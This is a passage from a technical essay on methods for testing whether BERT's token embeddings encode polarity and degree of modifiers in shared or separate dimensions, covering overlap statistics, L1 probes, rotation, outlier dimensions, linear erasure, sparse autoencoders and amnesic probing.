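The study also contains a convincing case of separation. One type of subject-verb agreement and one type of restriction on questions shared only 0.05 per cent of their units, well below the 1 per cent expected by chance. The sets are large enough for such a difference to be detectable. Even in GPT2-XL, the smallest of the models, the top 1 per cent is 768 of 76,800 units, so two random sets would share 7.7 units on average and would share none less than once in 2,000 draws. Part of the separation may come from depth. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched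 the components inside each layer, they found the units for subject-verb agreement mostly in the final layers and those for this kind of restriction mostly in the first ones. BERT's token embeddings form a single layer, so polarity and degree cannot be separated by depth there.

High self-overlap requires enough data. One of the additional data sets had only 40 sentence pairs, 20 in each half, and its two halves overlapped less with each other than the whole set did with the main benchmark. Kryvosheieva and colleagues attribute this to the small number of pairs. Splitting the degree modifiers in half would leave 49 words in each half, and these aren't matched pairs that differ in one respect, so their self-overlap could well be low.

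An earlier study shows how to interpret a near-zero overlap when the lists are short. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) ranked the 9,984 neurons of multilingual BERT by how much each affects the choice between singular and plural verbs, and took the top 30 for each of several sentence structures. They did the same for two tasks unrelated to agreement, one involving common word pairs such as *police officer* and the other plausible descriptions such as *red apple*.

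Two random lists of 30 neurons from 9,984 would be disjoint with probability 0.91, so the near-zero overlap between agreement and the unrelated tasks would be weak evidence by itself. But the agreement lists overlapped substantially with one another, though not in a copy of the model with random weights, so the procedure can find shared neurons when they exist. The contrast would be stronger with a self-overlap figure for the unrelated tasks, because a noisy list rarely overlaps with anything. Ranking neurons by their effect also avoids a weakness of probes that Mueller and colleagues cite from Antverg and Belinkov: a probe may find information the model does not use.

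### When degree determines polarity but the probes share nothing

Two properties can have disjoint lists even if one determines the other exactly. Take 99 modifiers ranked by degree, 33 low, 33 middle and 33 high. All the low and high ones prefer affirmative sentences, and all the middle ones prefer negative sentences. This is the three-part pattern from the linguistic literature without exceptions. Now cut the ranking in the middle and leave out the median word, which sits on the cut. That leaves 98 words:

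| | Affirmative | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Lower half of the degree ranking | 33 | 16 |
| Upper half of the degree ranking | 33 | 16 |

A word's exact place in the ranking determines its polarity. But both halves of the ranking contain the same share of affirmative words, so the binary labels for polarity and degree have a correlation of exactly zero.

Suppose the embeddings contain a coordinate *x* with the value −1 for low modifiers, 0 for middle ones and 1 for high ones. The degree probe will use *x*, because its average differs between the two halves of the degree ranking. The average of *x* is zero among both the affirmative and the negative words, so the L1 penalty keeps its coefficient in the polarity probe at zero unless other coordinates make it useful. A second coordinate, *y*, has the value 1 for low and high modifiers and 0 for middle ones. It separates the polarity classes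 perfectly but has the same average in both halves of the ranking.

The degree probe selects *x* and the polarity probe selects *y*, so the lists share no coordinates, even though *y* equals *x*² for every word. The embeddings contain the full dependency between degree and polarity, but two linear probes with binary labels do not detect it.

In *Connecting degree and polarity*, Bylinina and colleagues also infer from the lack of shared coordinates that if BERT encodes the dependency between polarity and degree, it must do so at some level other than the embeddings. In the example, however, the embeddings do encode the dependency, as a curved relation between two coordinates.

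The correlation between the two labels depends on where the cut between low and high degree falls. For the 99 invented words, the correlation between high degree and affirmative polarity is −0.5 if the cut is between the low and middle groups, and +0.5 if it is between the middle and high groups. As the cut moves up through the middle group, the correlation goes from −0.5 to +0.5, passing through zero.

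Bylinina and colleagues plotted polarity against degree for their list of real modifiers and fitted a parabola. The curve followed the three-part pattern only loosely, because the middle- and high-degree words varied more than the low-degree ones. A cut-off of 0.4 on such data could produce a weak correlation in either direction.

Even if the two labels correlate at 0.5, their probes may not share a coordinate. Suppose a coordinate correlates with the degree label at 0.4 and is related to polarity only through degree. Its expected correlation with the polarity label is 0.2. With 78 training words, the standard error is about 0.11, so coordinates that correlate with polarity by chance would often rank above this one.

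A degree probe with three classes would remove most of the problem. It would have one set of coefficients for each class, and those for the middle class would pick out *y*. In the example, the words with middle degree are the same as those with negative polarity, so the two lists should agree. Bylinina and colleagues already divide the modifiers into three equal groups by degree for their main experiment, so the labels for this test exist. One could also check for curvature directly by regressing each of the 20 polarity coordinates on the degree score and its square, then comparing the fit with that for random coordinates.

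### Reading one property from another's coordinates

An alternative to counting shared coordinates is to measure how well the coordinates selected for one property predict another. Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, did this for sentence vectors from BERT. They computed each vector by averaging the last layer's representations of all tokens in the sentence. For each of nine properties, they had a language model generate 1,000 pairs of sentences that differed mainly in that property. A tenth set paired unrelated sentences as a control.

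Three of the properties are closely related to polarity and degree. Negation pairs add *not*, as in "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". Intensifier pairs add a degree modifier, as in "The task is easy" and "The task is surprisingly easy". Karwa and Singh use "polarity" to mean a change to an antonym, as in "She passed the exam" and "She failed the exam", which is different from the polarity sensitivity of degree modifiers.

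Each of the 768 dimensions received a score for each property, which combined three measures. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, weighted 0.6, checked whether the dimension shifts consistently between the two sentences of a pair. The other two measures, weighted 0.2 each, were the mutual information between the dimension and the sentence's position in the pair, and the dimension's coefficient in a logistic regression after the least useful dimensions were repeatedly removed.

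A few top-scoring dimensions were enough to tell the two sentences of a pair apart. Classifiers reached 95 per cent of the full vector's accuracy with the top 8 dimensions for antonyms, 11 for negation and 19 for intensifiers. Classifiers using the 100 lowest-scoring dimensions did little better than guessing, with accuracies of 55.75, 58 and 51.5 per cent respectively.

Karwa and Singh then classified each property with the top 25 dimensions of every other property. The table gives the best result for five properties. The last column comes from comparing the lists of ten highest-scoring dimensions in their appendix.

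| Property | Accuracy, all 768 | Best other source of 25 dimensions | Accuracy, those 25 | Shared among the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.9775 | Negation | 0.895 | 1 |
| Negation | 0.9925 | Tense | 0.910 | 0 |
| Intensifier | 0.9925 | Quantity | 0.855 | 0 |
| Definiteness | 0.945 | Intensifier | 0.8425 | 0 |
| Tense | 0.9975 | Unrelated sentences | 0.915 | 0 |

Definiteness, the choice between *the* and *a*, has no obvious connection to intensifiers, and the top-ten lists for the two share no dimensions. But a classifier restricted to the top 25 dimensions for intensifiers still classifies definiteness correctly 84 per cent of the time. The two lists of 25 might share one or two dimensions, since the average overlap expected by chance is 0.8, but one or two are unlikely to account for all of that accuracy.

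Of the 45 pairs among the ten lists, seven share exactly one dimension and the rest share none. Negation and antonyms share dimension 96, negation and intensifiers share dimension 692, and antonyms and intensifiers share none. Random lists of ten dimensions would produce about 5.9 shared dimensions over the 45 pairs, so the observed number is close to chance. Many of the listed dimensions carry information about several properties, even though the lists look separate.

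Karwa and Singh attribute the antonym result to the similarity in meaning between negation and antonyms. Their other results don't fit this explanation well. The best source of dimensions for negation was tense, and the best source for tense was the control, whose dimensions came from unrelated sentences and should be close to arbitrary. If 25 nearly arbitrary dimensions can identify tense with 91.5 per cent accuracy, then the 89.5 per cent accuracy for antonyms from the negation dimensions may not reflect any special connection. Repeating the test with many random sets of 25 dimensions would show what accuracy to expect from an arbitrary set.

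This kind of reading may be easier from an average over a sentence's tokens than from the individual token embeddings. Adding *not* or *surprisingly* puts another token's vector into the average and changes the vectors of the surrounding tokens, so many dimensions can shift a little. With 1,000 pairs, a classifier can learn to combine these small shifts.

The test is easy to apply to the degree modifiers. In each training set, the researcher selects 13 coordinates for degree, fits a polarity probe to those alone and scores it on the test words. She compares its score with those of probes fitted to 1,000 random sets of 13 coordinates. If the degree coordinates predict polarity no better than random ones, this provides direct evidence, which an empty intersection does not, that they carry no special information about polarity. To allow for a curved relation, she can also give each probe the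 squares of its 13 coordinates, for both the real and random sets.

### Redundant coordinates

Two lists with no coordinates in common can predict the same properties because the information in a vector is partly repeated. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues measured this repetition in BERT in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020). They treated the embedding layer and the 12 layers above it as one set of 9,984 neurons, recorded each neuron's value over about 44,000 tokens and computed the correlation between every pair. They then grouped correlated neurons into clusters, kept one random neuron from each cluster and trained classifiers on only those neurons.

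On average over 11 tasks, removing 85 per cent of the neurons lowered accuracy only from 88.3 to 88.2 per cent. The clusters at this setting were loose, since an average correlation of roughly 0.3, positive or negative, was enough to group neurons together. One neuron can therefore replace another without being a near-copy of it.

The 85 per cent figure doesn't measure how much the 768 coordinates in a single layer of BERT's token embeddings repeat one another, and that redundancy may well be much lower. For part-of-speech tagging, 792 neurons remained, and a still looser setting lowered the number only to 764, close to the size of one layer. This would fit a pattern in which most clusters consist of the same coordinate in successive layers, because each BERT layer adds its output to its input and so passes on much of a coordinate's value. At a stricter setting, Dalvi and colleagues found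 that about 95 per cent of clusters stayed within one layer or neighbouring layers.

For the token embeddings, one could compute the correlations over the whole vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, since 98 modifiers are too few for reliable estimates. One could then count the clusters that contain both a polarity coordinate and a degree coordinate. This would detect when the polarity probe keeps one of two correlated coordinates and the degree probe keeps the other. Chance overlap would be higher than before. With 150 clusters of equal size, random lists of 20 and 13 coordinates would have a probability of about 0.18 of sharing no cluster.

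Clustering finds only pairwise correlations between coordinates, but a combination of many coordinates can replace one that correlates with none of them individually. Dalvi and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of neurons that kept at least 97 per cent of the accuracy on each task. They needed 290 neurons for part-of-speech tagging and 10 for deciding whether two questions mean the same. Trying every combination is not feasible, so they present each result as one minimal set, and other sets of the same size might do as well.

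The deletion test described earlier would show whether polarity can also be read from other coordinates. Rerunning the selection without the 20 polarity coordinates gives a second list that shares none with the first. If a probe on the second list is about as accurate, then even two lists for the same property can have no coordinates in common, and a lack of overlap between the polarity and degree lists would not be evidence that BERT separates the two properties.

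## Coordinates and directions

Counting shared coordinates only makes sense if a single coordinate is a meaningful unit. A linear probe doesn't require this, because its coefficients define a readout direction that may lie along one axis or have components along all 768.

### What changes when the space rotates

Suppose someone rotates all of BERT's token embeddings with the same 768 × 768 matrix *R*. The distances and angles between words stay the same, but each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones. A probe with coefficients *w* on the old embedding *x* has an exact counterpart with coefficients *Rw* on the new one:

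(Rw) · (Rx) = w · x

The best fit without a penalty is therefore equally good before and after the rotation. The same is true with an L2 penalty, because rotation preserves the sum of squared coefficients. But rotation changes the sum of their absolute values, which determines the L1 penalty. A readout direction of length 1 has an L1 penalty of 1 if it lies along one axis, and √768, or about 27.7, if it is spread evenly over 768 coordinates. After a rotation, an L1 probe will usually select different coordinates and often make different predictions.

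In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) calls a learning algorithm rotationally invariant if rotating the training and test inputs together leaves its predictions unchanged. Logistic regression is rotationally invariant with an L2 penalty but not with an L1 penalty. Even with L1, renumbering the coordinates doesn't affect the predictions, as *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) points out, but mixing the coordinates can change the predictions.

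Ng argues that the dependence on axes is an advantage when only a few inputs matter. He proved that the number of training examples an L1 probe needs grows logarithmically with the number of irrelevant inputs, whereas the number any rotationally invariant method needs grows at least linearly in the worst case. In his simulations with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 inputs, only one of which was related to the labels, the L1 error stayed low while the L2 error quickly approached 50 per cent as irrelevant inputs were added.

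The degree modifiers are a similar case, with 78 training words and 768 coordinates. If polarity depended on only a few coordinates, an L1 probe should clearly outperform an L2 probe on the test words. If the two do equally well, the short list of coordinates probably comes from the penalty.

One can also test the axes themselves:

1. Draw 200 random rotations of the 768-dimensional space.
2. Apply each one to the 98 embeddings, standardise the new coordinates and rerun the L1 procedure, including the choice of penalty.
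3. Compare the test accuracy in BERT's own axes with the 200 accuracies in rotated axes.

If BERT's axes give higher accuracy than at least 190 of the rotations, polarity is more concentrated along them than along arbitrary axes. If they rank near the middle, the 20 coordinates in *Connecting degree and polarity* are no more special than the 20 or so the procedure would select in any other set of axes.

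### Two examples in two dimensions

Suppose two coordinates have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. If the polarity readout is (1, 0) and the degree readout is (0, 1), they have no coordinate in common, but their outputs still correlate at 0.8 because each output is one of the two coordinates. A word with a high polarity output will usually have a high degree output too.

Now take the readouts (1, 1) and (1, −1), which share both coordinates. Their outputs are *x₁ + x₂* and *x₁ − x₂*, and the covariance of these outputs is

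Cov(x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) = Var(x₁) − Var(x₂)

The covariance is zero when the variances are equal, whatever the correlation between the coordinates. If the standard deviations are 2 and 1 instead, the covariance is 3 and the correlation between the outputs is 0.78.

| Readouts | Standard deviations | Shared coordinates | Angle | Correlation of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 90° | 0.8 |
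| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 90° | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 2 and 1 | 2 | 90° | 0.78 |

Counting shared coordinates gives the wrong answer in the first two rows, and the angle doesn't distinguish the three rows. Rotating the space by 45 degrees turns (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). The readouts then share no coordinates, but each still gives the same output for every word.

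Two readouts with no shared coordinates are always at right angles, because every product in their dot product is zero. Angles close to a right angle are common in a large space anyway. The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.036, so most pairs are within about four degrees of a right angle.

### Why BERT's axes might be special

A list of selected coordinates would mean very little if training did not favor particular axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* why one might expect training not to favor any. The residual stream is the running vector for each token, which every layer reads and adds to through matrices. One could therefore rotate the stream, adjust the matrices to match and get a model with identical outputs.

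Layer normalisation is an exception, because the mean it subtracts and the learned factor it gives each coordinate both depend on the axes. BERT applies it before the first layer, to the sum of the token, position and segment embeddings. A coordinate with a small learned factor in this normalisation has little influence on the first layer, even if a probe gives it a large coefficient. The output layer still uses that coordinate of the token embedding.

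Elhage and colleagues looked for special axes in a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values. To avoid relying on a cut-off for "extreme", they also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of a vector should look normally distributed, with a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the vectors.

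They then replaced layer normalisation with a version that treats all axes alike. The extreme values remained, so layer normalisation was not their cause in this model. Rounding errors were another possible cause, because computers add numbers of very different sizes imprecisely. But rotating a trained model barely changed its performance. Models trained with random rotations between the layers and the residual stream performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was close to 3.

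This left Adam, the optimisation method that Devlin and colleagues also used for BERT. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the typical size of that parameter's gradients. If the gradient is (1, 0.1), ordinary gradient descent moves ten times as far in the first coordinate as in the second, while Adam's first step is about equal in both, in the direction (1, 1) if we ignore the sign. If the space is rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.64, 0.78). Adam again takes a step like (1, 1), but rotating that step back gives (1.41, 0), so the direction of Adam's step depends on the axes.

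Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam produces special axes but did not claim to have proved it. In a later forum post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with two optimisers. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with gradient descent and momentum, which treats all axes alike. The model trained without Adam needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is direct evidence that Adam can produce special axes, though only from one small model.

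Other experiments confirm that Adam depends on the axes. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 trained much worse after its parameters were rotated. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), rotations across the entire parameter space hurt training more than rotations within layers, and rotating each neuron's incoming weights separately did no harm. The rotated models of Elhage and colleagues may have trained normally because their rotations mixed weights only within individual matrices. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) finds that two rotationally equivalent transformers trained with Adam diverge from the first step. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) finds that, in a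 classification problem, even a small rotation of the data could turn Adam's advantage over gradient descent into a disadvantage.

These experiments make it reasonable to look at single coordinates, but none of them shows that a linguistic property lies along an axis. Adam could align some features with the axes and still leave polarity spread over hundreds of coordinates.

### Outlier dimensions

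Some coordinates of BERT's contextual representations have a special role. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) identified two in bert-base-uncased, coordinates 308 and 381. Setting the layer-normalisation factors and biases at these positions to zero in all 12 layers, 48 parameters in total, raised BERT's loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to randomly chosen pairs of other coordinates raised it only to 2.31.

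Outliers in the layers need not come from the token embeddings. Kovaleva and colleagues set selected weights of the input embeddings to zero and concluded that the embeddings did not cause the distortion. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) traced BERT's most extreme coordinate to the embedding for the first position in a text and found no such outlier in the token embeddings. They also trained the related model RoBERTa with and without position embeddings, and the outliers appeared only in the version that had them.

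In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much individual coordinates contribute to the cosine similarity between tokens. When they removed the most influential coordinate from BERT's eleventh layer, the remaining coordinates explained only 4.6 per cent of the original variation in similarity. When they removed the top five from BERT's static embedding layer, the rest still explained 99.7 per cent.

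Outlier positions also vary between models. Luo and colleagues found different positions in models trained from different random starting values, and Kovaleva and colleagues found different positions in two published versions of BERT of the same size. Someone who repeated the polarity study on another BERT would therefore probably not find the same 20 coordinates, even if both models encode polarity in the same way. To compare the models, they would first have to match up the coordinates, or use directions and outputs instead.

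Coordinates with a clear function may still matter for the polarity and degree lists through word frequency. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied the last layer of eight models that predict text from left to right. In Pythia-12b, setting 36 outlier dimensions out of 5,120 to zero cut next-word prediction accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent, while zeroing 36 chosen at random had almost no effect. The outliers mainly raise the probability of frequent words such as *the*. In the output matrix, a token's value in many of these dimensions also correlates with its frequency.

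BERT uses its token embeddings as its output matrix, so a similar mechanism would leave frequency information in a few embedding coordinates, where the probes could detect it. But the pattern may not hold for BERT. Three of the eight models often deviated from it, and Macocco and colleagues cite an earlier study in which removing BERT's extreme dimensions made it predict frequent words more often, not less.

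The evidence for special axes is therefore good in BERT's later layers but weak in its token embeddings. One could measure the kurtosis of the token embeddings before and after a random rotation. A much higher value before the rotation would show that the axes are special there too. A value near 3 would not settle the question, because normally distributed features would also give 3, as Elhage and colleagues note.

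Nastase and Merlo (2024), in *Tracking linguistic information in transformer-based sentence embeddings through targeted sparsification*, conclude that linguistic information sits in specific regions of a sentence vector. They arranged the 768 numbers of a sentence vector from the model Electra in a grid of 32 by 24. A small network detected patterns in blocks of the grid and compressed them into five numbers, from which it had to recover the sequence of phrases in the sentence. When they restricted the network so that each detected pattern could affect only one of the five numbers, its F1 score fell only from 0.997 to 0.977. But each block holds 225 coordinates, and the network combines them with learned weights, so the result is compatible with directions spread over many coordinates. Repeating the experiment with rotated sentence vectors would show whether the original axes are needed.

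### Superposition

A space of 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 directions at exact right angles, but a model may have many more properties to represent. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained very small networks to store artificial features. When features were rarely active at the same time, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions by using directions that weren't quite at right angles, which is called superposition. Each feature then interferes slightly with others, but this has little effect if they seldom occur together.

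One of their solutions stored five features in two dimensions, as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. If the first feature lies along the first axis, the other four have values of about 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 on that axis, so the first coordinate responds to all five features. Someone who tested it with only the first feature might call it that feature's coordinate.

If BERT's embeddings work like this, each of the 20 polarity coordinates probably carries information about many other properties, and polarity has some weight on most of the other 748 coordinates. The 20 coordinates then describe only part of the polarity readout direction. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, the 20 largest coordinates account for about 18 per cent of the squared length. If embeddings were normally distributed with uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, a readout from those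 20 coordinates would correlate at 0.42 with the full readout. If the full readout divided words into two equal classes, the 20-coordinate readout would classify 64 per cent of them correctly.

The polarity probes reached 74.7 per cent on the test words, so this simple version of superposition doesn't fit the result if the classes were equal in size. Polarity could be concentrated in fewer coordinates than a random direction would be. But real coordinates are correlated, so 20 of them can carry information about many others, and unequal classes would raise the accuracy that a weak probe can reach. The rotation test accounts for both, because rotated embeddings have the same words, labels and class sizes.

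### Angles adjusted for covariance

The plain angle failed in the two-dimensional examples because it ignores how the coordinates vary together. An adjusted version includes their covariance matrix Σ:

ρ = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

Here *u* and *v* are the readout directions for polarity and degree. The result is the correlation between the two readouts' outputs over the words used to estimate Σ, which is 0.8, 0 and 0.78 for the three rows of the table. Rotating the space does not change it.

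To apply this to the modifiers, one would fit probes with an L2 penalty, so that the choice of axes doesn't affect the directions. The covariance matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries, too many to estimate from 98 words, but one could use the 30,000 embeddings in BERT's vocabulary instead. The adjusted angle would then describe how the two readouts vary over the whole vocabulary, including names and fragments of words. The average directions from BERT's output layer could also replace the fitted probes, since the polarity and degree labels behave roughly like linear thresholds on the embeddings.

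Small samples make directions noisy, which pushes ρ towards zero and makes two properties look more separate than they are. Splitting the words into two halves helps correct this. Suppose the polarity direction from one half and the degree direction from the other give a ρ of 0.10, while the two polarity directions give 0.30 and the two degree directions give 0.25. Dividing 0.10 by √(0.30 × 0.25) gives a corrected ρ of 0.37, which is no longer small.

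The comparison is informative only if each property's two directions agree much better than directions fitted to shuffled labels. If they do, a corrected value near zero would be evidence for separation, while a value near 1 or −1 would be evidence against it because the probes would be measuring nearly the same quantity.

Nastase and Merlo (2025) show in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* that two vectors with a cosine near zero can contain the same information, which is a reason not to rely on angles alone. They represented each sentence both by the average of its token vectors and by the vector of a special token that BERT-like models place at the start. In Electra, the two vectors were almost at right angles, yet a system trained to detect phrase structure in one could also detect it in the other. They compared vectors for sentences, not readout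 directions.

### Outputs on held-out words

A simpler comparison correlates the two probes' outputs on words they weren't trained on. In each fold, one fits a polarity probe and a degree probe, records both weighted sums for the 19 or 20 test words, and subtracts each probe's average within the fold. One then correlates the two sets of outputs over all 98 words. Training words are unsuitable because flexible probes reproduce their labels almost exactly, so the outputs would correlate about as strongly as the labels do.

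Even on test words, the two probes' outputs may correlate because affirmative words tend to have a particular degree. Subtracting each probe's average output within each of the four combinations of polarity and degree removes this effect, leaving only the variation among words with the same two labels. One can also remove the variation that log word frequency explains.

A remaining correlation near zero would be evidence of separation. If both probes used the same direction, words of the same class with higher polarity outputs would also tend to have higher or lower degree outputs, so a strong correlation of either sign would be evidence against separation. With 98 words, a true correlation of zero gives estimates between about −0.2 and 0.2 most of the time, so a result of 0.1 is compatible with both complete separation and moderate sharing. Repeating the test with shuffled labels would show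 how much correlation arises only because BERT's coordinates are correlated with one another.

### Erasing one property and probing for the other

Linear erasure changes the embeddings so that a linear probe can no longer find one property, then tests whether it can still find the other. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, in 2020. It trains a linear classifier for a property and removes the part of each vector that lies along the classifier's coefficients *w*:

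x′ = x − (w · x / w · w) w

It then trains a new classifier on the changed vectors and repeats the process until classifiers do no better than guessing.

INLP suits large data sets better than a list of 98 words. An unpenalised classifier can fit any labels on 78 training words if the vectors still have at least 77 independent dimensions. Each round removes one dimension, so training accuracy could stay at 100 per cent for about 690 rounds, and by then most other information would be gone too. The researcher would therefore have to stop when accuracy on held-out words falls to the majority rate.

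LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes a property in a single step. Let *c* be the covariance of each coordinate with the polarity label, and μ the average embedding. For a label with two classes, LEACE computes

x′ = x − c [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

Every coordinate of *x′* then has zero covariance with the label. On the data used to compute *c* and Σ, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the vectors and always predicts the same probabilities. Among linear changes with this effect, LEACE alters the vectors least.

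In the first two-dimensional example, if the polarity score equals *x₁* and the degree score equals *x₂*, then *c* is (1, 0.8), and erasing polarity turns (*x₁*, *x₂*) into (0, *x₂ − 0.8x₁*). The best remaining readout correlates with degree at 0.6, down from 1. Deleting only the polarity coordinate would have left degree unchanged, but polarity would still be readable from *x₂* with a correlation of 0.8. In the second example, erasing *x₁ + x₂* leaves *x₁ − x₂* unchanged. Counting coordinates missed both the overlap in the first example and the separation in the second, but erasure detects them.

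With the modifiers, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Estimate Σ from the whole vocabulary and *c* from the training words of one fold.
2. Erase polarity from all 98 embeddings.
3. Check that a new polarity probe does no better than the majority rate on the test words. If it does better, the erasure is incomplete.
4. Fit a new degree probe and compare its test accuracy with that of a degree probe on the original embeddings.
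5. Repeat this for every fold, then erase degree and probe for polarity.
6. Repeat everything with shuffled polarity labels, to see how much damage erasure does when there is no polarity to erase.

If degree accuracy stays at about 72 per cent after polarity is erased, and polarity accuracy stays at about 75 per cent after degree is erased, that would be evidence that BERT represents the two properties separately. A drop towards the majority rate, much larger than the drop with shuffled labels, would be evidence against this. A small drop is harder to interpret, because correlated labels share some information even if BERT has a separate direction for each. If two scores correlate at *r*, erasing one removes a share *r*² of the other's variance.

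The sample also limits what erasure can detect. Suppose the degree probe misclassifies eight words after erasure that it classified correctly before, and three words change in the opposite direction. Accuracy falls by five percentage points, but a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur by chance about 23 per cent of the time. Linear erasure also does not remove nonlinear relations. If polarity depends on the square of a degree coordinate, each property can remain after the other is erased.

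### Sparse autoencoder features

If individual coordinates are poor units, a researcher might look for better ones before fitting a sparse probe. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called features, and reconstructs each vector as a sum of these directions weighted by non-negative activations. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping most activations at zero. There can be far more features than coordinates, so in principle an autoencoder can separate properties in superposition. The probe then uses the feature activations in place of the 768 coordinates.

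Tests of this idea in 2025 were mostly disappointing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared probes on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 classification data sets. They concentrated on difficult conditions, such as few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Probes on autoencoder features did better on some data sets, but adding them to the ordinary methods and choosing the best method for each data set by validation brought no consistent improvement. The condition with few training examples is most like the case of the 98 modifiers, and a good set of features should have helped most there.

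Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result the same year. They trained probes to recognise harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the original vectors worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests missing from its training data. Sparse probes on autoencoder features could fit the training data with about 20 features but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority in its research.

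These studies tested classification accuracy, but features that don't improve accuracy could still be useful for interpretation. For that purpose, they should at least be reproducible. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data from the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. In a set of 131,000 features, only about 30 per cent were shared across the runs. The features for polarity and degree could therefore be disjoint in one autoencoder and overlap in another.

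Training an autoencoder on BERT's token embeddings is also difficult because there are only about 30,000 of them. Suppose an autoencoder has 6,144 features, eight times the number of coordinates, and uses 20 for each token. An average feature is active for about 98 tokens in the vocabulary, but for only 0.3 of the 98 modifiers. Most features would not be active for any modifier, and a probe could use only those active for several. A study of polarity and degree with such features would need to train autoencoders from several random starts and count, for each autoencoder, how many features appear in both of the polarity lists obtained from two halves of the words.

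## Testing whether the model uses the coordinates

Someone who finds 20 polarity coordinates might claim that polarity is decodable from BERT's token embeddings, that BERT stores it in those 20 coordinates, or that BERT uses them to predict words. Accuracy on held-out words is evidence only for the first claim. Testing whether BERT uses the coordinates requires intervening on them, by changing their values and measuring what BERT then predicts.

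BERT's output layer can leave a decodable property unused. Coordinate *j* adds *t_j e_j* to a word's score, where *t* comes from the sentence and *e* is the word's token embedding. If *t_j* is the same in an affirmative sentence and its negation, the coordinate contributes nothing to the difference between the word's scores in the two sentences. But *e_j* might still separate affirmative from negative words perfectly because it tracks something correlated with polarity, and a probe would then select this coordinate first.

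### Decodable properties that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless, then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. From 392,702 training pairs they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense was constant, it could not help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They repeated the procedure with pairs whose subjects were all singular, and again with pairs whose objects were all singular.

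The table gives the results for a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training | Probe accuracy, property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Most of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random starting embeddings and all the training data, accuracy for tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. It stayed above 50 per cent even when they also limited the training data to past-tense sentences.

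An artificial task that used no natural language gave the same result. The networks were trained to classify whether two strings of *a*s and *b*s began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe could predict from a string's vector whether the string contained a *c*, with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors encoded less of this irrelevant information, although they performed the main task equally well.

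BERT's case differs because polarity helps with its training task of predicting missing words, so the experiments don't suggest that BERT ignores polarity. But they show that the probe's score of 74.7 per cent isn't evidence that BERT relies on it, since a probe can score higher than that on a property the network didn't need for its task.

### Removing a property and predicting words

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested directly whether bert-base-uncased, the BERT version in the polarity study, uses a given property. They removed the property from the last layer's contextual representations with iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and passed the result to the output layer. If BERT uses the property, its word predictions should get worse. Any damage to the vectors could have that effect, so they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison.

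Without any removal, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of the words correctly. This is high because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common class | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
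| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
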